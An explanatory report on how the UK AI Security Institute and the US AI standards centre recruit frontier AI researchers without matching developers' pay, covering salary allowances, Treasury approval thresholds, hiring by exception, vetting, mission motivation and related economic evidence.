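# How public bodies recruit frontier AI researchers without matching industry pay

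## What frontier AI researchers earn and what public bodies can pay

Several governments now run institutes that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. These institutes need frontier AI researchers, meaning scientists and engineers with hands-on experience of building such models, testing them, or aligning them (getting them to behave as their makers intend). The companies that build the models, known as developers, want the same people and pay far more than any government institute. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institutes rely instead on draws, which are features of a job other than pay that lead someone to accept a lower salary. The four common draws in this field are a public mission, access to several companies' unreleased models, freedom to publish, and service for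 a limited time. The larger the pay gap, the stronger these draws must be, and the gap grew quickly in 2025.

### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. It began in April 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100m. In November 2023 ministers made it permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. It took its present name in February 2025. AISI tests models before and after their release and does its own safety research, but it has no regulatory powers. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced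 that the government would break up the science department and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister. AISI's *About* page gives its funding as £66m per financial year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of £360m, which is presumably a total over several years, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at £66m. The Chancellor added £120m in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

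AISI says it has "100+ technical staff" and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The AI minister also spoke of over a hundred technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). In May 2026 The New York Times counted "roughly 100 employees", but that figure probably covers only the technical staff, with the full payroll being larger. The technical number is the more relevant one for recruitment. In about three years AISI has had to persuade a little over a hundred specialists to join and stay, and to replace those who left.

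The equivalent US body is a centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Congress gave it up to $10m for the 2026 fiscal year. A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed $100m and an end to the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre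 could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and other staff have left, according to the Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre's budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the same story.

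### Pay at the developers

The most useful recent figures come from OpenAI's British subsidiary, because it has to file accounts and its London office is near AISI's. For 2025 the company reported £87m in salaries and £168m in shares for 110 staff, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, which summarises a Guardian report. That is an average of about £791,000 in salary and £1.53m in shares. The year before, salary and shares together averaged £1.1m.

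The £2.3m average covers 110 people whose pay varies enormously. The London office is OpenAI's largest research centre outside the United States, but it also houses sales, marketing and government affairs teams. AI researchers are paid the most, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Guardian story. That suggests an experienced researcher earns more than the average. But a few huge awards can raise an average considerably. With 110 staff, a single £20m package would add about £180,000 to it. The typical OpenAI employee in London may well earn much less than £2.3m.

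Anthropic's costs offer a rough check. Its employee bill came to $1.7bn in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is about $1.28m a year, or roughly £955,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May. This is an average across every job in the company, and it is not a salary figure, because an employee bill can include benefits and payroll taxes as well as pay. Meta reportedly offered a handful of people multi-year packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Those offers are a poor guide to the market for most researchers, but they explain some of the jump in OpenAI's numbers, since companies raise pay to stop rivals from poaching their staff.

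Shares make up about two-thirds of the average London package. AISI cannot offer a stake in a company whose value might multiply, and neither can independent non-profit evaluators such as METR, which also tests frontier models and sometimes works with AISI. Both are therefore at the same disadvantage against the developers, but they also compete with each other for researchers. A non-profit can pay a high salary if its donors agree, so a researcher who has already decided to give up equity will compare AISI and METR on salary and on the work itself.

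AISI pays much less. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a special allowance on top of the normal civil service salary, according to the AI Security Institute's advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on its model transparency team, which had a June 2026 deadline. AISI asked for hands-on research experience with large language models and a strong record of published or otherwise visible work, but expected to hire at £85,000 to £95,000, or £105,000 to £115,000 for exceptional candidates. The average OpenAI employee in London received about sixteen times AISI's top advertised salary, or more than five times excluding shares.

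AISI pays well by British standards, since £145,000 is about 3.6 times what a typical full-time worker earns. But it could not match the developers' pay even if the pay rules allowed it. A hundred technical staff at OpenAI's London average would cost about £232m a year, three and a half times AISI's annual budget. The US centre's $10m would pay for three such staff.

### What the draws have to be worth

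Economists have a standard way of thinking about someone who takes a worse-paid job by choice. The pay that a worker gives up in exchange for a feature of the job they value is called a compensating differential. Night shifts and dangerous work usually have to pay more for the same reason in reverse. Applied here, a person accepts the public job when

w_public + v_public ≥ w_company + v_company

where w is annual pay and v is what the job's other features are worth to that person, expressed in pounds a year. The term v_public covers the four draws and anything else the person likes about the public job. The term v_company covers the attractions of the company job, such as helping to build the newest models. Moving the terms around gives

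v_public − v_company ≥ w_company − w_public

so the draws must beat the company's own attractions by at least the pay gap.

The table compares public and private pay for two hypothetical researchers, using OpenAI's London averages to estimate what each would earn at a developer. To be cautious, it counts only salary for the mid-career researcher, but it counts both salary and shares for the senior one. The public-sector figures include AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary.

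| Annual figures | Mid-career researcher | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at a developer | £791,000 | £2,318,000 |
| AISI salary | £110,000 | £145,000 |
| AISI pension contribution | £17,000 | £21,000 |
| What the draws must be worth | £664,000 | £2,152,000 |

The mid-career gap depends on which figure stands in for industry pay. Using Anthropic's cost per worker would raise it to about £830,000, and using OpenAI's 2024 London average would raise it to about £970,000. Even at the low end, AISI's non-salary attractions have to be worth about six times the salary it pays. Tax narrows both gaps, because the UK taxes high earnings more steeply, but both remain large. The gaps also recur each year a researcher stays.

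Valuing a public mission at £2m a year is less implausible than it may seem, partly because v_company can be negative. Someone who thinks AI developers are moving recklessly may dislike working for one, and would need some of that £2.3m just to put up with it. A safety lead left OpenAI in October 2026, calling its culture broken and saying that AI companies were nowhere near careful enough, IT之家 reported. For someone with those views, the attractions of a public job have less to make up for.

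The other is that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has a great many. A researcher who has held a developer's shares for several years may be able to live on £145,000 with no real change in circumstances. That researcher could be willing to give up far more pay for a public mission than an equally talented colleague with rent to pay and no savings. If this is right, rising pay at the developers makes AISI's recruitment harder by widening the pay gap for everyone, but also easier by increasing the number of people who can afford to ignore it.

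### Who has moved, and what their moves show

Some senior people do make such moves. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. Leung stepped back from that full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At less senior levels, AISI advertises that its staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The New York Times found that many AISI staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages.

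The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, gave up equity rather than salary. A technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, he sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was heading for $900bn. An undiluted stake would have grown about 225-fold. Hogarth told the newspaper that the choice had been "expensive" but right, and mentioned having a mortgage.

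Not everyone at AISI gave up this much pay. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so he moved from one public salary to another. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, was 25 in May 2026 and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. He gave up a potential industry salary rather than one he was already earning. A researcher who comes from a university may be getting a pay rise. The gap in the table applies only to people who could have got the company job, and the public record does not show how many of AISI's hundred or so technical staff could have.

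Leung helped to set up the institute, and so made the decision when the rewards at the developers were smaller. The average package at OpenAI in London more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. What attracted a recruit in 2023 may not be enough to attract the same kind of person now, so the early hires, though prominent, are weaker evidence about today's market.

An institute's staff are a poor guide to what researchers in general would accept, because it needs only a hundred or so people and will naturally find those who value its draws most. Suppose that 5,000 people had the right skills, that 4,900 of them would give up £50,000 a year for the draws, and that the remaining 100 would give up £700,000. The average across all of them is £63,000, less than a tenth of what the mid-career job requires. An institute could still fill 100 posts, though not a 101st, and anybody who interviewed its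 staff would come away thinking that researchers in general care more about public service than about money.

Real preferences do not fall into two neat groups, but the same lesson applies. AISI's hires show that enough researchers will accept its terms to staff it at its present size, but not what most researchers would accept. They are also a poor guide to what would happen if the institute tried to grow to 500, because each further hire would have to come from people who value what it offers besides pay a little less. The New York Times has already described recruiting as a challenge for the institute. Small organisations have an advantage because a body that needs only a few dozen specialists can recruit from the minority who most value those other benefits.

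That matters for proposals to set up an international AI body, which would probably start small and would hire from the same minority under different rules. Its staff would be international civil servants, like the staff of the United Nations and other intergovernmental organisations. The body's own staff rules would set their pay and conditions, and staff would not be allowed to take instructions from any government, including their own.

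## How civil service pay and hiring rules were adapted for AI researchers

AISI advertises salaries above the ordinary civil service scale. Its top rate of £145,000 includes a base salary of £71,525, which is all a civil servant on that scale would receive. AISI also hires many of its technical staff without the open competition that the law normally requires. Its adverts had both features by 2024, early in the institute's growth, so it is hard to know how well its non-salary attractions would have drawn recruits on standard terms. AISI still pays far less than the developers, but the higher salaries made the job affordable for people without savings, and hiring without open competition removed a regulatory delay.

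### How AISI builds a salary

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has five levels for technical staff, numbered 3 to 7. At each level, it pays a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance. The figures below come from its 2026 advert for its model transparency team, except the last column, which applies AISI's 28.97% employer contribution to the base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
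|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | £10,762 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 | £12,803 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 | £16,814 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 | £20,721 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | £20,721 |

At Level 7, the allowance is slightly more than half of total pay. AISI pays pension contributions only on the base salary, so its contribution of £20,721 is about 14% of total pay. If it also paid contributions on the allowance, it would contribute £42,007. Promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 raises pay by £10,000 to £20,000 but does not increase the pension contribution, because both levels have the same base salary.

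According to the AI Security Institute (AISI) *Careers* page, staff receive the allowance in their normal pay and can spend it as they like. The smaller pension matters because pensions are usually one of the civil service's best ways to compete with private pay. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that the civil service pension effectively closes about half of the pay gap with the private sector. For a senior researcher who could earn £2.3m at a developer, AISI's contribution covers about 1% of the gap.

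The allowance is very large by civil service standards. The UK government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026) lists minimum salaries of £86,000 for deputy directors, the lowest senior grade, and £135,000 for directors general, two grades higher. A Level 7 researcher's base salary is well below the deputy director minimum, but the allowance brings the total above the director general minimum. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert offered £100,000 to £162,500 for someone to co-lead an organisation of about 200 staff. A new director at the bottom of that range would have a lower salary than any Level 5 researcher.

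The pay bands do not seem to have moved since 2024. DSIT's advert *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) gave a base of £35,720 at Level 3 and £68,770 at Level 6, with total pay from £65,000 to £135,000, the same range as those levels have now. The bases have since risen by 4%, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has cut the allowances by the same amount in pounds. Another AISI advert shows the same pattern at Level 4, with identical total pay on a base £1,700 lower. The change adds a little to staff pensions, about £800 a year at Level 6. Developers' pay rose steeply over the same period.

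The rules on pay below the senior grades may explain some of this. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) limits the increase in a department's pay costs to 3.5%, and any new or larger allowance counts towards that limit. Allowances under the government's pay framework for digital, data and cyber staff, the usual way to top up a scarce specialist's salary, are exempt. The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* page describes them as non-pensionable additions whose maximum depends on grade and a skills assessment. AISI's advert places its researchers outside that framework because the work needs deep expertise in frontier AI safety. This presumably lets AISI pay more than the framework would, but unless the Treasury has agreed separate terms, any increase in AISI's allowances has to fit within the same 3.5% as other people's pay rises.

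Departments can ask for a larger increase, but they have to show that savings will cover the cost in the medium term. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, normally decides. Officials can approve cases affecting fewer than 500 staff if the extra increase is under one percentage point. A 4.5% rise on £145,000 is £6,525, which would matter little to a candidate with an offer from an AI developer.

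The allowance looks small next to industry pay. Without it, a mid-career Level 5 researcher on £110,000 would earn £58,040, and the gap with a developer's pay would grow by only about 8%. But £58,040 is much harder to live on in London than £110,000, so the allowance probably matters most to people who are willing to give up a developer's pay but aren't sure they can afford to.

### Going above £145,000

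AISI could legally pay above its top rate. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires the Chief Secretary's approval for a new appointment with total pay above £174,000, or a bonus above £25,000. Base pay and allowances both count towards the pay threshold, so AISI could not use the technical allowance to avoid it. The Treasury presents the rule as a form of scrutiny and says it does not cap pay, so in principle AISI could pay a researcher £300,000 if the Chief Secretary agreed.

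A department must apply for Treasury approval before it advertises the job, and its most senior official and a minister must both support the case. The application goes through the Cabinet Office to the Treasury, which asks for at least three weeks to review it. If the Chief Secretary allows extra room to negotiate with an exceptional candidate, the department cannot mention this in the advert. The Treasury can fine a department up to five times the pay package for breaking the rules.

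A public body that expects to need many such salaries can ask for a delegation, which is advance permission to fill a set number of posts above the threshold. The usual conditions would be awkward for AISI. Nobody appointed this way can earn more than the body's chief executive, and AISI's director post pays at most £162,500. If the Treasury treated the director as chief executive, this cap would rule out every salary the delegation was meant to allow. The Treasury also expects bodies to aim for the lower quartile of private pay. At OpenAI's London office even that could be well above £174,000, although the company's accounts do not show how pay varies between staff.

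Until July 2025 the threshold for ministerial approval was £150,000, according to Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval*. AISI's top rate is £5,000 below that, which suggests that the scale was designed to avoid asking ministers about each senior hire. AISI's advertised scale now stops £29,000 below the current threshold.

Secondments offer a way round the threshold. A secondee works for one organisation while still employed by another, and pay that a private employer covers in full needs no approval. If the public body reimburses part of it, only that part counts towards the threshold. In the Treasury's example, a secondee earns £250,000 and the public host reimburses £100,000, so only the £100,000 counts. A researcher could therefore work at AISI on a full private salary. But the employers best able to pay for this are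 the developers whose models AISI tests, so a researcher on their payroll would have a conflict of interest.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not treat its pay as settled. In 2026 it advertised for a pay and reward lead to work on "non-standard reward approaches" and help it keep "globally scarce talent", and called this work a top priority for the director and the chief technical officer. Pay seems to have been less prominent when AISI's director and research director, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) summarised their letter as a warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and reported no request about AISI's staff or salaries. A request for higher salaries would more naturally go to the Treasury. The only pay figure in the summary came from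 OpenAI, which valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity.

### Hiring without open competition

The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* explains that the law requires the civil service to select people "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* allows the Commission, the independent regulator of civil service hiring, to exempt some appointments, either because the needs of the civil service justify it or to support a government employment scheme. These appointments are called exceptions, and the Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments, secondments and appointments of people with highly specialist skills.

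Departments approve most exceptions themselves, and the Commission audits them afterwards. Kate Owen, then the Commission's interim chief executive, listed the cases that need its approval first in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. A department must ask before it appoints someone for more than two years, uses a second exception for the same person within 12 months, or extends a senior appointment that the Commission had approved. It also needs approval for any salary at or above the minimum for Pay Band 2, the grade of director. That minimum was £97,000 when Owen wrote and has been £105,000 since April 2026. AISI's Level 5 also starts at £105,000, so AISI needs the Commission's permission for every Level 5, 6 or 7 researcher it hires by exception.

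The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached it in 2024 because seeking approval for each person separately would be slow. The people AISI wanted were used to going from application to onboarding in about a week. The department argued that the team had an urgent goal and needed AI skills that it could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals" with AISI, which let a department make several exceptional appointments before it knows who the candidates are, provided it keeps to agreed conditions. For AISI, these conditions covered the type of role and the way it assessed people, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported its hires to the Commission, which gradually allowed it to make more of them and later offered the same arrangement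 to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists hires made by exception from April to September 2025, plus a few notified that October. A bulk approval covers a group of people whom the department has already named. Fifteen of the 33 entries are AISI hires, all on 24-month temporary appointments. They include the heads of testing and alignment, several research and software engineers, and a chief information security officer. Base salaries on AISI's scale are all well below the Pay Band 2 minimum, so the Commission almost certainly counts the technical allowance as salary. The list excludes lower-paid staff and people whose names the government withholds, so the true number of AISI hires by exception is higher.

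The other 18 entries are all secondments, including 12 lawyers at the Competition and Markets Authority and four academics working with the Foreign Office. Other public bodies mostly use these approvals to borrow people temporarily. AISI is still unusual in using them to hire its own staff, even though the Commission presents the pilot as a model.

The one-week figure describes what candidates expect, and the Commission does not report how long AISI actually takes. AISI's 2026 advert lists up to six stages: an application review, a screening call, a technical assessment and three interviews. A class approval removes the wait for the regulator, which is probably the least predictable part of the process, but it does not shorten the rest.

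AISI also advertised publicly for temporary staff. A job site's copy of a 2024 AI Safety Institute advert, which anyone could read and answer, gives the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)" and the length as 12 to 24 months. AISI recruited its director through ordinary open competition, with a panel interview and an expectation that the new director would stay for at least three years.

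### Nationality and security vetting

AISI can offer technical jobs to people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. Non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status in the UK. The wider eligibility for technical jobs matters because the pool of qualified people is small and many of them live in California.

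Security vetting is harder to relax. New researchers on the transparency team must pass a criminal record check and a basic personnel check before they start, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for counter-terrorist clearance. That clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher moving from San Francisco could start work fairly quickly but might not qualify for counter-terrorist clearance until a 24-month appointment was almost over. AISI says not all of its roles need vetting, so this mainly affects its national security work.

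### What the American centre can use

US law similarly lets the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, grant an agency direct-hire authority when the agency faces a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The agency must still announce the job, but it can skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. Agencies can also hire into the excepted service, which is outside the normal competitive process. In December 2023 the Office authorized agencies across the government to use both routes for AI work.

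The US government can set special salary rates of up to a little under $200,000 for jobs it struggles to fill. Section 5377 of Title 5 of the US Code allows higher pay for up to 800 critical positions across the government. The limit for these positions is about $250,000, the salary of a cabinet secretary, unless the President approves more.

At the exchange rate used earlier for Anthropic's costs, the first ceiling is about £147,000, almost the same as AISI's Level 7, and the second is about £186,000. The US centre's legal powers to hire and pay people therefore look broadly comparable to AISI's. Special pay rates would not solve the centre's bigger problems, which are a small budget and rapid turnover of leaders.

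### Objections to the special terms

The most obvious complaint about the allowances is that they are unfair, since a civil servant on the same base salary as a Level 7 researcher earns half as much without one. In May 2026, after the government announced that year's pay limits, Civil Service World's *Civil servants to get 3.5% pay rise* quoted union officials who were unhappy about pay for everyone else. One said that most of the union's members still had no system for moving up their pay range, and argued that the new flexibility for specialists "will not be enough". The officials were objecting to low pay elsewhere in government, which is an argument for extending special allowances to other specialists rather than abolishing AISI's. Allowances of £50,000 each for a hundred researchers cost £5m a year, under a tenth of AISI's budget, but the cost would grow quickly if every department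 with hard-to-fill technical jobs offered them.

The second objection is that each exception slightly weakens the requirement for open competition, which exists to stop officials from giving jobs to friends and political allies. In the summer of 2024 several appointments by exception across the civil service attracted public attention. DSIT's *Response* to a question about them explained that many of the department's recent exceptions were technical staff for AISI. Gisela Stuart (2024), the head of the Civil Service Commission, reminded department heads of the law in a letter that August. The Commission then reviewed the exceptions that departments had approved for themselves in July and August. It was largely satisfied with their procedures but made six recommendations, including clearer justifications and better tracking. All 70 organisations it regulates reported back for the Commission's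 *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026), and roughly half had carried out the recommendations in full.

Some evidence suggests that departments handle exceptions badly. The Commission found 234 breaches of its recruitment rules in 2024–25, up from 71 the year before, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?*. A common breach was failing to get approval for exceptions above the salary threshold. The Commission attributes the increase to a wider audit that caught breaches departments had not reported. The total covers the whole civil service, so it is better evidence about how easily departments get these rules wrong than about AISI.

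In its account of the pilot, the Commission denies "lowering standards" and points to AISI's technical interviews, its regular reporting and the public lists of senior appointments. Owen adds that people hired by exception are still civil servants, bound by the same code of conduct. This is a good answer to the worry that AISI might hire unqualified people, since its technical assessment is probably harder than a standard civil service interview. It does less to address the worry about openness, because the Commission helped design the pilot and then declared it a success without publishing any comparison with jobs filled through open competition.

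The public lists also miss many of AISI's researchers. They cover only salaries at or above the Pay Band 2 minimum, and AISI expected to make most of its 2026 transparency hires at Level 4, where the maximum salary of £95,000 is below that minimum. If it made those appointments by exception for two years or less, the department could approve them itself and the names would never appear on the lists. Outsiders would have to rely on the Commission's audits to learn whether AISI had chosen those people fairly. This seems a larger gap in oversight than the class approvals, since those do produce a list.

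## Working for a public mission

AISI's technical allowance makes a government job affordable, but a researcher with a far better-paid offer still needs a reason to want one. People who have taken these jobs usually point to the mission, which can attract them in at least three ways. Some believe in the goal, which for AISI is making advanced AI less dangerous. Some want to influence government decisions. Others are relieved to stop doing work that also speeds AI up. A political decision can remove one of these attractions without affecting the others, and a rival employer can often match one but not another.

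### Why Irving joined, and what other staff say

The fullest first-hand account comes from Geoffrey Irving, who joined AISI in April 2024 after about ten years in AI and machine learning. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he argued that safety work was progressing too slowly to keep up with advances in AI. He thought many safety methods would work given enough time, but all still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on them. He believed that most people at the developers meant well but that the market constantly pushed them to put speed first, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices.

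Irving based his case for influence on where one more person would make the most difference. He argued that every kind of safety work was short of staff, but that the shortage was worst in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. The argument weakens as more people act on it. Irving wrote that it would be bad if every safety researcher worked near policy, and the hundredth specialist to join an institute presumably adds less than the tenth.

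Irving was relieved to leave the developers. Safety research inside a company makes models safer, but it also helps the company move faster. Irving thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, yet found them "uneasy to live in day to day". This unease lowers v_company, the value of the developer job's other features in the earlier pay inequality. It can affect even people who think the developers' safety teams do good work, so it draws from a wider group than outright disapproval of the companies does.

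AISI's staff may be relieved not to be building the models, but some of their work still helps the companies that do. Xander Davies, whose team looks for ways around models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies strengthen their systems with AISI's help. A company with better safeguards can probably release a powerful model sooner.

Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026), which he wrote as he prepared to leave for family reasons and start a non-profit, gives the same reasons, says they still hold, and adds detail about influence. Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made around a summit in May 2024. AISI's test results on Anthropic's Mythos model later circulated widely in the British and other governments. He also found that working in government became easier over time,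 because good results earned the institute more freedom.

When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety work to advise on policy, because he believed the best research needed a developer's models and computing power. Two years later he called that "a bad take". Some work goes most smoothly inside a company, but he thought the companies' safety teams had settled on a narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink. He concluded that AISI sometimes did good work because it was in government and sometimes because it was an independent research organisation.

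A non-profit such as METR can offer researchers the same goal and relief as AISI, and a developer's safety team can offer the goal and some influence over the company's own models. Only a government body can offer direct access to ministers, so AISI's advantage over METR is mostly influence.

Other staff give similar but shorter explanations. Ian Hogarth, the chair, told The New York Times that he believed in getting the technology right and that government had a role in it. Jade Leung said that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with the institutions that had to respond. Both are senior people speaking publicly, with good reasons to make the institute sound attractive. Irving's first essay appeared on AISI's own website and ended by inviting applications. His second is better evidence because he was leaving, although he planned to keep advising AISI and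 still encouraged people to apply. His move to a non-profit is also informative, because he kept the goal and the relief but gave up most of the influence.

### Why a shared mission lowers the price of a worker

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, economists at the London School of Economics, explain in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) why an employer benefits from hiring people who share its aims. In their model, an organisation hires one worker for a project that can succeed or fail. The worker's effort, e, is also the probability of success, and it costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the organisation and, if the worker cares about the mission, θ to the worker, apart from any money. The organisation cannot observe effort, so it pays a bonus, b, for success.

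The worker gains b + θ from success and so chooses

e = b + θ

Motivation therefore does the same job as money. If the worker has no good alternative, the organisation does best by paying

b = (π − θ) / 2

or nothing at all if the worker values success more than the organisation does. Suppose that π is 0.6 and the guaranteed wage is zero. An indifferent worker gets a bonus of 0.3 and puts in effort of 0.3. A worker with θ of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 and puts in effort of 0.4. The organisation pays less and gets more.

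The result changes when other employers pay well. The worker's overall payoff is (b + θ)²/2, and this has to match what the worker could get elsewhere, which can be called u. The bonus then becomes

b = √(2u) − θ

so outside pay sets the price and motivation earns the employer a discount. With u at 0.18, the indifferent worker demands a bonus of 0.6, which is everything the project is worth, and the organisation gains nothing by hiring. The motivated worker accepts 0.4. Once u passes 0.32, even the motivated worker costs too much.

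In this model, an employer free to set pay would respond to rising private salaries by raising its own. AISI's pay bands have hardly moved since 2024, while OpenAI's average package in London more than doubled in a year. If b stays at 0.4, a 36% rise in the outside offer u, from 0.18 to 0.245, raises the motivation a recruit needs by 50%, from 0.2 to 0.3. These numbers are only an illustration, but under the model frozen pay would leave the institute choosing from a smaller and more committed group each year.

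Workers in the model earn bonuses, whereas AISI pays mostly fixed salaries, which probably makes the match between worker and mission matter more at AISI. With no bonus, effort in the model equals θ, so someone who doesn't care about the mission makes no effort. Real researchers also work for their reputations and because they enjoy it, but an employer that cannot pay for results depends heavily on people who already want them.

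Someone who cares about the goal could instead take the developer's salary and give the money away. The £664,000 gap for a mid-career researcher would cover six AISI salaries of £110,000, before tax. Besley and Ghatak argue that people may still prefer to do the work themselves, because donors cannot fully control how an organisation uses their money and because people value being personally involved. In AI testing, a skilled researcher may also be harder to replace than a donation, since more money does not quickly produce more people who can do the work.

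### Whether better pay drives out public-spirited applicants

If motivation can make up for lower pay, a public body might worry that raising pay would attract less motivated people. Three field experiments have tested this by changing how an employer advertised a public-service job.

In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents to work in poor and violent areas. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes how researchers randomly chose 65 of 106 recruitment sites to advertise 5,000 pesos a month, while the other 41 advertised 3,750. All applicants sat an exam that measured intelligence, personality and interest in public service. Applicants at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous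 jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, so higher pay did not attract less motivated applicants.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) made job offers at random to eligible applicants. About 43% accepted at the lower wage and 58% at the higher one. Higher pay also made up for unattractive postings. At the low wage, each extra ten kilometres from home cut acceptances by 2.7 percentage points, while at the high wage distance had almost no effect. The researchers estimated a labour supply elasticity of about 2, meaning that a 1% rise in the wage would bring roughly 2% more workers. They did not measure whether the better-paid recruits did the job better.

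An experiment in Uganda, reported in *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019), suggested the opposite. In 2012, the development organisation BRAC was recruiting women as community health promoters, and Deserranno varied the earnings that potential applicants heard about. The experiment tested how 6,845 women perceived the job and how another 4,863 responded to the chance to apply. Advertising higher earnings brought in 36% more applicants, but women took higher pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. This discouraged the most public-spirited women from applying, the group that stayed longest and performed best.

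The third experiment tested career prospects instead of pay. Zambia was creating a new health care post in rural communities, where two recruits would more than double the average community's health staff. According to an earlier working paper on the study, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, the recruitment materials emphasised benefits to the community in the control districts and career opportunities in the others. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) found that the career message attracted less public-spirited applicants, but only among the less talented. The extra applicants at the top were more talented and just as public-spirited, and these were the people who got the jobs. They went on to do better work, and the paper reports that child malnutrition fell by 25%.

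The Zambian result is probably the most relevant to AISI, because AISI also hires only from the top of its applicant pool. An employer that rejects most applicants can accept a less committed average applicant. The Ugandan result is a warning about what an offer signals, but this is a small risk for AISI. Its top salary is about a sixteenth of the average package at OpenAI in London, so a rise to £200,000 would hardly persuade anyone that the job was no longer public service. Fear of attracting people motivated mainly by money is therefore a weak reason to hold down AISI's pay.

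None of the experiments shows how many researchers would accept AISI's terms. The Mexican experiment offered wages close to the applicants' previous average of 4,276 pesos, one 12% below it and the other 17% above. A researcher choosing AISI over a developer may be giving up 85% or more in pay, and an elasticity measured near market pay is very weak evidence of behaviour that far below it. All three experiments also involved local service jobs in poorer countries and tested how pay or career prospects affect motivation. None measured how much money a person would give up for the mission itself, which is what a government institute most needs to know.

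### How the draw broke at the US centre

Besley and Ghatak expected public bodies to be vulnerable to changes of mission, because an election can replace the people in charge, and their successors may set aims that differ from the ones staff joined to pursue. Morale and productivity then fall until the body has recruited people who prefer the new aims. The US centre went through several changes of this kind in 2026.

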